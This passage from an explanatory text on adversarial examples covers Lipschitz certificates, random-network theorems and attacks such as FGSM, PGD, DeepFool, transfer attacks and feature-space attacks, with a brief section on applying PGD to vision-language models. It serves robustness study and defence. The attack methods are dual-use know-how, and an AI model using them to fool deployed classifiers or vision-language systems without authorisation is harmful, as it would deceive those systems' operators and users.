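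For AlexNet, the same formula certifies only a tiny radius. If the bounds apply to pixel values between 0 and 1 and an image has a generous margin of 10, the radius is about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one step out of 255 in a single colour value, is a perturbation of 0.0039. This is more than 400 times the radius, so the certificate covers no other 8-bit image.

The requirement is even harder to meet under an L-infinity budget. On a CIFAR image, a budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, and an L2 certificate covers all of them only if the margin exceeds about 2.5 L.

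The Lipschitz constant L indicates robustness only when compared with the margin. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten would multiply both the margin and L by ten, leaving every decision and certified radius unchanged. A claim of robustness based on a small Lipschitz constant therefore needs the margins too.

### Why the product overestimates

Replace the second matrix of the worked example with [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its operator norm is also 3, so the product bound is still 9. But this matrix triples vectors along (1, 1) and leaves those along (1, −1) unchanged, the opposite of the first matrix. With both hidden units active, the two layers together multiply the input by

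[[2, 1], [1, 2]] × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] = [[3, 0], [0, 3]],

and every change grows exactly threefold. The product bound is only exact when the direction that one layer stretches most comes out of it pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

With ReLU, how much a small change can grow depends on which hidden units are active. At the input (1, 0), the second hidden unit is off, and the two layers together act as the matrix [[4, −2], [2, −1]], whose operator norm is 5. No other combination of active and inactive units gives a larger norm, so the Lipschitz constant of the altered network over all inputs is 5. Near (1.0, 0.9), however, a small change grows at most threefold.

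The certified radius depends on which constant is used. At (1.0, 0.9) the altered network has logits (3.0, 2.7) and a margin of 0.3. The product bound gives a certified radius of 0.024, the true global constant gives 0.042, and the local value of 3 gives 0.071, which is again the exact distance to the decision boundary. In this case the bound can also be improved with little extra computation. The gap between the logits depends only on the difference between the two rows of weights, (1, −1), whose length is 1.41, so the gap can change by at most 1.41 × 3 = 4.24 times the size of the perturbation, and 0.3 / 4.24 is also 0.071.

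Scaman and Virmaux measured the overestimate on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid of points for the largest local growth, which gives a close approximation to the true constant from below. They compared it with the product and with their own method, SeqLip, which takes consecutive layers in pairs and looks for the pattern of active units that best aligns each pair:

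| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is about five times too large with four layers and more than 1,100 times too large with ten. Misalignment can explain such errors. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if each layer had one dominant direction and these directions were random, each step between layers would reduce the achievable growth by a factor of π. Five linear layers have four such steps, so the product would be about 97 times too large. Real layers have several strong directions, and training may align some of them, so the correction for a given network can be much smaller.

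For AlexNet with a different set of weights, they found a product bound of 36.2 million, about 46 times the product of the bounds that Szegedy and colleagues published for the same architecture. SeqLip reduced it to 5.45 million, but this is not a strict guarantee because they kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer to make the calculation feasible. They say it is unknown whether such values are close to the true constant.

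### The Jacobian and the cost of an exact answer

The local growth at a single input is much easier to calculate than the global constant. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of all the logits with respect to all the inputs. For a ReLU network it is

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a one for every active unit and a zero for every inactive one. The norm ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which an infinitesimal change at x can grow, and the corresponding singular vector is the direction in which it does so. Backpropagation and the power method give both without writing out the matrix.

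The Jacobian describes the network only within one linear region. In the altered example, the nearest point where a hidden unit switches off is 0.36 from (1.0, 0.9), so the figure of 3 is exact up to that distance. In a large image classifier, the nearest boundary may be extremely close to the original image, and the Jacobian at that image gives no guarantee about a perturbation that crosses the boundary.

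The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs, so calculating it exactly requires finding the achievable pattern of active and inactive units that gives the largest norm. The 512 hidden units of the MNIST network described earlier have up to 2⁵¹² patterns, a number with 155 digits. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is below a given value is NP-hard, even for two layers with ReLU between them. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof constructs weights for which finding the constant would also give the maximum of a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Because this is a worst-case result, the constant can still be calculated exactly for particular small networks.

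### Bounds that hold near one image

A certificate for one image needs a bound only within the perturbation budget around it. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020) calculates such a bound by leaving out hidden units that stay inactive throughout that region, since they cannot pass on any change. For a hidden unit with weights a, a perturbation of norm ε can move the weighted sum by at most ε‖a‖. If the sum would still be negative after increasing by that amount, we can drop the unit's row from the weight matrix before calculating the norm.

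In the original worked example at the input (0.4, 0.9), the first hidden sum is −0.1 and its row of weights has length 2.24, so the unit stays off for every perturbation shorter than 0.045. Removing that row lowers the first layer's bound from 3 to 2.24 and the network's bound from 9 to 6.7, which is still above the true local value of 5. The remaining error comes from the second layer, whose bound of 3 allows for changes in any direction. Here only one hidden value changes, and the layer stretches that change by 2.24.

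Avant and Morgansen chain the layers by using the largest possible change after one layer as the limit on the change entering the next. For small perturbations, their bounds on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on AlexNet were well below the product of the norms. The bounds approached that product for large perturbations because fewer units are then certain to stay off. Calculating the bound for one image took 2 seconds on the MNIST network and 72 minutes on AlexNet. Avant and Morgansen expect that chaining single-layer bounds still overestimates how much a change can grow, especially in deep networks.

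Analysing all the layers together avoids much of this overestimation. The best-known method of this kind, LipSDP, expresses the relations between units as one large semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices), but the computation required rises steeply with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. At each layer, the method calculates the range of every unit's input over the chosen region. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if the whole range is positive, 0 if it is all negative, and anything between 0 and 1 if the range includes zero. When every slope in a layer is fixed, the layer is linear over that region, and the method multiplies its matrix with the next layer's before calculating any norm. In the altered example, this gives exactly 3.

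As they shrank the region around an input, their bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at its centre, which no valid bound can go below. They tested only fully connected networks, some with random weights and others trained on MNIST, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large convolutional classifier. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) avoids solving semidefinite programs by deriving a family of explicit formulas. ECLipsE-Fast, an earlier fast method from Xu and Sivaranjani, is a special case of this family, and the paper reports tighter bounds than that method.

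### Random networks already have adversarial examples

A large Lipschitz constant means only that the network greatly enlarges the distance between some pair of inputs, and that pair may be far from any real image. Theorists have separately studied whether a given input has an adversarial example nearby, and have answered the question for networks with random weights, as networks have before training.

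The argument starts with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x, where x has d components. In high dimensions a random w is almost perpendicular to any given x, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step along w changes f by ‖w‖ per unit length, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reverse the sign. For a 224×224 colour image, √d is about 388, so the step is about 0.26% of the image's norm.

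In 2021, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that random ReLU networks behave similarly. For any fixed nonzero input x, with high probability, a single step along the gradient of norm at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d reverses the sign of the output. The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, despite the ReLU boundaries inside it, so the network is nearly linear over the length of the step.

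The theorem requires the depth to stay fixed as the input dimension grows, and its constant increases exponentially with depth. The width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, must also exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and that power grows with depth. This width condition holds if all the widths are polynomial in one another, but not if one layer is exponentially wider than another. In earlier proofs, Daniely and Shacham required each layer to be much narrower than the one before, and Bubeck and colleagues covered only two-layer networks.

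In *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, Montanari and Wu (2023) removed the upper limit on width and extended the result to a broad class of activation functions besides ReLU. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction the attack uses. Their result holds in the limit where the input dimension and the widths both go to infinity. For two layers and the most general activations, they prove that the attack's probability of success approaches one, but not how quickly.

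Some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that for large enough d, a random network with at least d³ layers of suitable width gives almost the same output for every input on the unit sphere. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its output barely depends on the input, which also makes it useless as a classifier. For an MNIST digit, d³ is about 482 million.

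These theorems show that the weakness can be present before the network has seen any data, so training doesn't have to introduce it. They don't establish that the weakness remains after training. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones.

### Does depth make the growth worse?

The product bound suggests that a small change should grow exponentially with depth. In a common initialisation for ReLU networks, the weights of a square layer of width N have a standard deviation of √(2/N), so that the layer preserves the length of a typical vector. When N is large, the operator norm of such a layer is close to 2.83, so ten such layers multiply the product bound by about 33,000.

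The true constant grows far more slowly. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that for random networks with one output, no biases and H hidden layers, the Lipschitz constant for L2 distances is, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

√(d · ln(eH)).

Going from 10 hidden layers to 20 raises this expression by about 10%. An earlier upper bound for general random networks grew exponentially with depth. The new result requires layers much wider than those of practical classifiers, with N at least on the order of d H⁶ ln(eH).

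Dirksen and colleagues proved a weaker result for networks with random biases. For common choices such as Gaussian biases, their upper bound is proportional to √d (√H + √ln N), while the lower bound is the same as for networks without biases. Depth may therefore matter more with random biases, but the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of depth. For L-infinity distances without biases, the constant grows in proportion to d rather than √d, because small changes to every pixel add up across the image.

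Training changes the weights, so trained networks must be measured separately. In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) measured how much predictions change when random noise is added to every weight matrix and every layer's activations. If each layer contributes equally and the contributions are independent, their squares add, and the total change grows as the square root of depth. Multiplying the correction in each of D residual blocks by 1/√D cancels this growth. Plain fully connected networks roughly followed the square root, while standard convolutional networks and vision transformers showed little or no growth. But random noise spreads over all directions, while an attacker looks for the few that grow most, so a network can strongly amplify a chosen perturbation even if its response to random noise doesn't grow with depth.

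## Crafting an input that changes the final decision

AlexNet's layer bounds leave room for a tiny change in the pixels to alter its decision, but they can't show that such a change exists. Szegedy and colleagues showed it in 2013 by searching for one. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the perturbation δ that would

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to two conditions: the network classifies x + δ as l, and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

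Solving this exactly is generally too hard for a deep network, so they minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

instead. The loss is low when the network gives class l a high probability, and c sets the penalty for a larger perturbation. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced class l. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, follows gradients and uses earlier steps to estimate how the loss curves. If the loss were convex, the method would find the smallest perturbation. A network's loss is not convex, so a smaller one may exist.

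On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, where distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σδᵢ²/n). A typical value therefore moved by less than two of its 255 steps. Szegedy and colleagues published some of the altered images, and AlexNet classified all of those as ostriches. For a 224×224 colour image, this distortion corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.5, far above the tiny radius that the layer bounds certified. The smallest change that fools AlexNet has a norm between that radius and 2.5.

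In a comparison on MNIST, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, made the digits barely readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Crafted perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 caused every digit to be misclassified. One of the two classifiers had no hidden layers, so the weakness doesn't require depth. A strong penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed to fool such a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

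### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, and under an L-infinity budget ε, the change is largest when every input moves by the full budget in the direction of its own weight:

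δ = ε sign(w), which gives w·δ = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε m n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget per pixel stays the same as n grows, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

For a CIFAR image, n is 3,072. With weights of size 0.02 and a budget of 8/255, the aligned changes add up to 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 = 1.93. If each pixel moves by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.035, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. Both perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity norms, and both may look like faint noise to a person.

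To apply this argument to a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss L near x with its linear approximation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL·δ.

The gradient ∇ₓL now plays the part of w, so the best step within the budget is

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one forward and one backward pass to craft an input, whereas L-BFGS needs many. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" hypothesizes that FGSM works because networks built from ReLU and similar units are designed to be nearly linear so that they are easier to train.

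With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised a linear softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. This budget is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white and remain readable. A budget equivalent to the smallest step of an 8-bit image was enough to make GoogLeNet classify an ImageNet photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

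Training with random noise also prepares a network poorly for such an attack, because the noise's expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero. Maxout networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise.

### Carrying the gradient back to the pixels

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the backpropagation used in training as far as the pixels. As in training, it starts at the logits with p − t, the predicted probabilities minus the desired ones. For a ReLU network, the gradient at the pixels is

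∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … Dₙ₋₁ Wₙᵀ (p − t),

which is the transpose of the Jacobian multiplied by p − t. Each D removes the contributions of inactive units. Max-pooling sends a gradient only to the position that supplied the maximum, and a residual connection adds the gradient from the block's output directly to the part that came back through F.

In the worked example at (1.0, 0.9), the gradient calculation for training stopped at the hidden values, where the gradient was (−0.867, 0.867). One more multiplication gives the gradient at the inputs, (−2.60, 2.60). FGSM keeps only the signs of this gradient, so with a budget of 0.06 it moves the inputs by (−0.06, +0.06), the same shift that changed the decision in the earlier comparison of two shifts.

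An attacker can also backpropagate from the margin instead of the loss, by placing 1 at the correct class, −1 at the strongest rival and zeros elsewhere. The margin's gradient with respect to the inputs is (9, −9), so FGSM lowers the margin by 18ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 0.9/18 = 0.05. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) generalize this calculation in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*. If the linear approximation were exact, the smallest successful L-infinity budget would be the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. For an L2 budget, the gradient's length replaces that sum, and the best step uses the gradient itself rather than its signs.

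Using the margin helps when a network is very confident. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, p − t approaches zero and so does the gradient of the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's size, but it fails if the entries become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The margin's gradient doesn't shrink this way.

### Objections to the linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x can grow in proportion to the number of inputs n, just as the perturbation's effect does, so the relative effect stays constant. They enlarged MNIST's threes and sevens from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%.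 Changing the predicted class of 99% of the test digits required perturbations with L2 norms of 4.6 and 31 respectively. Both amount to about 0.16 per pixel, although the second classifier had over 50 times as many inputs.

This experiment shows that adding pixels need not make a classifier weaker, but it added them by interpolation, so the new pixels mostly repeated the old ones. The score w·x then grows with n because the image and the weights stay as aligned as before. With random weights, as in the theorems on untrained networks, w·x typically grows only with √n, and the original argument holds. Whether adding pixels weakens a classifier therefore depends on how closely its weights match what distinguishes the classes.

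Tanay and Griffin constructed a set of images on which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. Each image had 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly, so an attacker had to turn that half grey to change its decision, which anyone would notice.

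They also noted that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are imperceptible and look like noise. The linear argument alone doesn't explain this difference.

A different objection is that networks are not linear enough for the argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an exact method for dividing the line between two images into segments on which a ReLU network is linear. If the argument held literally, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same segment, but the line between them crossed many segments. For a normally trained MNIST network, the median line in the FGSM direction had 1.36 times as many segments per unit length as a line in a random direction. Gradients along the line also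 differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur regard this as refuting the argument's basic assumption, and it does refute the claim that both images share one linear region. But how the logits change along a line depends only on the gradient's component along that line, and comparing whole gradients can show large differences in directions the attack never takes. FGSM can succeed as long as that component mostly keeps its original sign.

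The linear approximation also gets worse as the perturbation grows. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) compared the linear prediction of the smallest successful perturbation with the true value for every MNIST test image, and the two agreed closely only when the perturbation was small. For small budgets ε, the share of images that an FGSM attack newly misclassified grew approximately in proportion to ε, in both linear classifiers and deep ImageNet networks. An L-infinity budget of only 0.2 of one 8-bit step caused 10% to 25% additional errors in all their ImageNet networks, though saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change.

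Cubuk and colleagues attribute the common pattern to the many images whose two highest logits are close together, rather than to depth or dimension. In their tests, more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50/255 changed the decision to the class that had ranked second. The small gap between logits explains which images fail first and which class replaces the correct one. But it makes an image vulnerable only if the logits respond strongly to small changes in the pixels. Their account does not explain this sensitivity, though linearity in many dimensions is one possible cause.

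### Projected gradient descent

FGSM calculates the gradient once and then takes a step as large as the whole budget, by the end of which the gradient may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the budget. For an L-infinity budget, Π clips each pixel to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, and can repeat the run from other starting points and keep the image with the highest loss. A targeted version instead steps to lower the loss for a chosen class.

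PGD is meant to find how high the loss can go in the worst case within a fixed perturbation budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an MNIST network they had trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 PGD runs of 100 steps each. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the errors that the strongest attack caused.

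Even PGD might miss the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. To see how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues started 100,000 runs from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but with very similar losses. They inferred that other attacks using only gradients would be unlikely to do much better, but acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss.

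Badly chosen settings can also make PGD fail. In that MNIST test, 40 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the permitted range is 0.6 wide. A run that starts on the wrong side of the range may therefore end before it reaches the best perturbation.

More PGD steps don't help if the gradient is uninformative, a condition known as gradient masking. Suppose the network in the worked example first rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1. Its output is then constant between rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD leaves the input where it started. But (0.94, 0.96), the adversarial example for the original network, rounds to (0.9, 1.0) and gives the logits (0.5, 1.4), so the decision is still wrong, and by a larger margin than without rounding. A failed PGD attack therefore doesn't show that no adversarial example exists.

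### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

PGD needs a budget before it can start. *DeepFool* (2015) instead estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the decision on a given image. For a binary linear classifier that decides by the sign of g(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it:

δ = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

For a network, DeepFool replaces g with the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's, and w with the gradient of that gap. It calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats from the new point until the decision changes. The total perturbation is the sum of the steps. As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, DeepFool can stop exactly on the boundary, so multiplying the total perturbation by a number slightly above 1 pushes the image across.

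At (1.0, 0.9), the gap is 0.9 and its gradient is (9, −9), so DeepFool's first step is (−0.05, +0.05). This step reaches the nearest point on the boundary, (0.95, 0.95), at a distance of 0.071. The result is exact because both hidden units stay active along the way.

DeepFool changes the input much more than necessary when it starts from (0.4, 0.9), which the network assigns to class 2. The first hidden unit is off at this point, so it does not contribute to the gradient. The gap is 4.2 and its gradient is (−3, 6), so the first step leads to (0.68, 0.34). The network chooses class 1 there, and DeepFool stops after a change of 0.63. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.65, 0.65), only 0.35 from the start. DeepFool misses it because the first hidden unit switches on during the step, after which the gap closes faster than predicted.

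DeepFool's perturbation is therefore an upper estimate of the distance to the boundary. Averaging this estimate over a test set, usually after dividing by each image's norm, is a convenient way to compare networks. But a network can appear robust because DeepFool took poor paths to the boundary, and the average can hide a few images that lie very close to it. Balda and colleagues add that DeepFool's perturbation may be large enough to see because the method doesn't limit its size, while FGSM keeps its perturbation within a set limit but may not change the decision.

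### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples work only on the network for which they were made. They divided MNIST's training images into two halves with no images in common. Networks A and B learned from the first half and network C from the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456 units. On unaltered test images, all three had an error rate of about 2%. The attack then looked for the smallest successful perturbation of each test image:

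| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted on A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Crafted on B, distortion 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Crafted on C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Crafted on A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Crafted on B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Crafted on C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
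| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The original perturbations caused errors in only 5% to 8% of cases when transferred between networks with different training images, still at least twice the rate for random noise of about the same size. The attack stops as soon as the first network changes its decision, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the image correctly. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The networks are therefore weak in some of the same directions, even when they share no training images. Transfer was much stronger between A and B, which had the same training data, so the training data mattered as well.

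One explanation, from the linear argument, is that networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights will be partly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples made on a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network in 84.6% of cases. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared errors, but not all of them. Stevinson and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how networks arrange features in superposition.

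Averaging several networks gives little protection when their weaknesses overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The group misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples made against all twelve networks with a budget of 0.25, and still misclassified 87.9% of those made against just one member.

### Vision-language models

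The same methods also apply to models that take an image and answer in text. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same PGD update and describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. A vision-language model usually converts the image into vectors that its language component processes along with the question. The model has no single class margin, but an attacker can define a loss from the probability of the correct answer and backpropagate its gradient through both components to the pixels, even in a larger model.

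That makes it possible to search for adversarial examples, but we can't predict from it how often the search will succeed. The error rates above come from much smaller classifiers, most of them trained on MNIST. A vision-language model can also give an answer that is partly right or worded differently, so its measured error rate depends on the scoring method as well as the attack and the budget.

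## Crafting an input that changes a chosen hidden layer

The attacks described so far aim at the logits, but an attacker who has the weights can start backpropagation from any layer. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues used this to make a hidden layer encode one photograph almost as if it were another. Their method needs a source image s, a guide image g from a different class, and a layer k. With φₖ(x) as that layer's representation of x, they look for the image x′ that would

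minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(g)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − s‖∞ < ε.

The calculation uses no class label. The budget was usually 10/255, and the optimiser was a version of L-BFGS that keeps each pixel within fixed limits. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions minimised nearly the same distance, but here the budget keeps the result looking like the source.

In the small network from the worked example, suppose the source is (1.0, 0.9), with hidden values (1.1, 0.8), and the guide is (0.9, 1.0), with hidden values (0.8, 1.1). The two hidden representations are 0.424 apart. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker's best input is (0.94, 0.96), which gives hidden values of (0.92, 0.98). This reduces the distance to the guide to 0.170, 40% of the original, and the network assigns the input to class 2, as it does the guide. With a budget of 0.04, the distance falls only to 60% of the original, and the network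 still assigns the input to class 1.

### How close the match gets

Most of the tests used Caffenet, a variant of AlexNet. Sabour and colleagues divided the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no progress. The averages for three layers were:

| Layer | ε = 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
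| Normalisation after convolution 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected 2 (FC7) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A late layer is much easier to match than an early one, probably because the perturbation has passed through seven layers of weights by FC7 and only two by the second convolution. The number of activations doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the attack came closer to the guide at the third convolution, which has 64,896 activations, than at the normalisation layer before it, which has 43,264.

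The results hardly depended on which images were paired. A budget of 5/255 was enough to bring the FC7 ratio below 0.8 in 99.9% of more than 20,000 pairs. With a budget of 10/255 and 100 random pairs, Caffenet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to the source's class. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network and two networks trained on photographs of places assigned it to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

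A representation can be close to the guide's and still be unlike that of any real photograph. Sabour and colleagues tested for this by comparing the nearest neighbours of the altered image with those of the guide. In Caffenet's FC7, all three nearest neighbours were the same in 71% of pairs, and at least two were the same in 95%. They also fitted a Gaussian distribution around the guide, using 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours, and measured how well it described the altered image, the neighbours left out and some more distant ones. Finally, they compared the directions from each point to those 15 neighbours. By these last two measures, the altered images looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood, whereas images made with Szegedy and colleagues' attack on the class label did not fit the Gaussian around their own nearest neighbour. An image can do well on these tests partly by being close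 to the guide, since the Gaussian was centred there, so they add less to the evidence from the distance ratios than three independent tests would.

The method did not always work. On a small network for MNIST and CIFAR-10, some images needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. After Caffenet was trained further on a dataset of photographic styles, its logits were still easy to match, but the search at FC7 often stopped far from the guide.

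The effect does not require training on photographs. With random orthonormal weights, the FC7 ratio at 10/255 was 0.12, the same as in the trained network, and with ordinary random weights it was 0.26. This fits the theorems on random networks, although a ratio of 0.12 may mean less in a random network, where the representations of all photographs could already be close together.

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument explains this attack. They replaced the network up to FC7 with its linear approximation at the source and solved the same problem. The resulting images never came closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, so a single linear approximation is too crude for matching a whole representation. This result doesn't refute the linear argument for ordinary adversarial examples, because changing a class is easier and requires progress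 along only one direction, the gap between two logits.

### What a match guarantees

If the match is exact, so that φₖ(x′) = φₖ(g), layer k + 1 of a feedforward network receives the same input for both images and produces the same output, as does every later layer. The logits and the decision are therefore identical, and no method that uses only activations from layer k onward can tell the two images apart. Activations in earlier layers can still differ.

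This holds only if the match covers everything the later layers take as input. In a residual network, that means the output of a block after the addition, F(x) + x, because different inputs to a block can produce the same F(x). In a vision transformer, it means the vectors for the class token and all the patches. Matching the class token alone is enough only after the last block, because the classification layer uses only that token.

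Real attacks leave some distance r between the two representations. If the layers after k can enlarge a distance by at most a factor L, the argument for the certified radius applies again, with the guide in place of the original image. The network must give x′ the guide's class if

r < (guide's margin) / (√2 L).

In the small example, the guide's margin is 0.9 and the second layer's factor is 3, so r must be below 0.212. With a budget of 0.06, r fell to 0.170, which guarantees class 2. With a budget of 0.04, r fell only to 0.255, and the decision did not change.

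The condition becomes much stricter at earlier layers. With Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for AlexNet and a guide margin of 10, r must be below 1.77 at FC7, 0.14 at the last pooling layer, and 0.0017 at the third convolution, even if we ignore the pooling that follows it. These are worst-case limits, so the network may still choose the guide's class at a larger distance. But a ratio such as 0.12 doesn't by itself guarantee that class, because the remaining distance may exceed the limit and lie along a direction that the later layers stretch strongly.

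### Different images with nearly the same representation

One might expect that an image whose last hidden representation is almost the guide's must at least begin to look like the guide. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by removing the pixel budget. They took two unrelated images, x₁ and x₂, and changed x₁ freely to minimise

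‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂,

where R is the representation just before the output layer of a ResNet-50. The search was free to turn x₁ into x₂, which would have matched perfectly. With a normally trained network, it instead tended to stop at an image that still looked almost exactly like x₁, although its representation was nearly the same as that of x₂. Distance in this layer is therefore a poor measure of whether two images look alike.

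Some such pairs must exist in any network of this shape, because R compresses 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 activations. How easily an attacker finds one depends on what the network has learned as well as on how much it compresses the image. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search on networks of the same shape that they had trained to resist small L2 perturbations, and the results resembled x₂. When they also limited the size of δ, the search on the normal network matched the target closely while staying near x₁. On the robust network, it could not match the target closely until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

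### The Intermediate Level Attack

A match made on one network does not carry over well to others. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of Sabour and colleagues' altered images, but they usually didn't choose the guide's class. In 2019 Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, used a hidden layer specifically to improve transfer. Their method has no guide image. It starts from an adversarial example x′ made by some other attack and records how x′ changed the chosen layer:

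Δ′ = φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x).

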